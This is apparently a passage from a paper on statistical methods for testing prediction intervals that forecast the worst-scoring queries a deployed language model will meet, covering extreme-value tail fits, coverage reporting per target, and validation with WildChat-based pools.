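The tenth-highest score is a sensible minimum because the pool is a sample. The highest score varies about four times as much from pool to pool as the tenth-highest, so using it as the target would mostly measure chance. Existing pools can therefore test a hundredfold extrapolation from 100 queries, where the ten fitted points represent the top 10% of queries. Testing the same extrapolation from 1,000 queries, as in the running example, requires a million scored queries per target.

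The same limit applies to prediction intervals for the worst query. Suppose a researcher repeatedly splits a pool of 100,000 queries at random into an evaluation set and a deployment set of 90,000. The riskiest query in the pool will be the worst query in about 90% of the deployment sets, however many splits the researcher makes. With deployment sets of 10,000, it appears in only about 10% of them, so the worst query varies enough to test the intervals.

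Researchers should report the results separately for each target. If an interval covers the truth 99% of the time on 17 targets and 60% of the time on the other two, its average coverage is 95%, which would mislead a developer studying either of those two behaviors. Researchers should also use the variation between targets to estimate the uncertainty of the average. If coverage varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 19 targets has a standard error of 2.3 points, no matter how many evaluation sets they draw from each pool.

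Breaking coverage down by side and by distance would help find the cause of a failure. If the truth lies above the upper limit increasingly often as $n$ grows, the tail is probably heavier than exponential. Misses below the lower limit that become more frequent as $n$ grows suggest that the tail bends downward. If coverage is already poor at short distances, the interval probably misjudges the random error. Running the same code on an artificial pool with an exponential tail would reveal programming mistakes, because the studentized interval has to reach 95% coverage there.

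Researchers can also use the pools to estimate the tail shape more directly. The top 1% of 100,000 queries gives 1,000 excesses, which reduces the standard error of the shape estimate to about 0.03, from 0.33 with nine excesses. That would be enough to distinguish a shape of 0.1 from zero. In the running example, 11% of upper limits are too low if the shape is 0.1, compared with 2.5% if it is zero. Shape estimates from many targets could then be used to set a prior for the Bayesian interval, as long as the interval is tested on different targets from those used to estimate the prior.

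Random draws from one pool make the test queries independent and keep the population fixed. A stricter test on the 99,225 system prompts would draw the evaluation set from some of the 21 domains and take $Q(n)$ from the rest. A researcher could also measure how much coverage an interval loses when users change what they ask, by drawing the evaluation set from the earlier conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and $Q(n)$ from the later ones. Williams and colleagues found that simulations based on 100,000 WildChat conversations predicted recent ChatGPT rates with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent private data.
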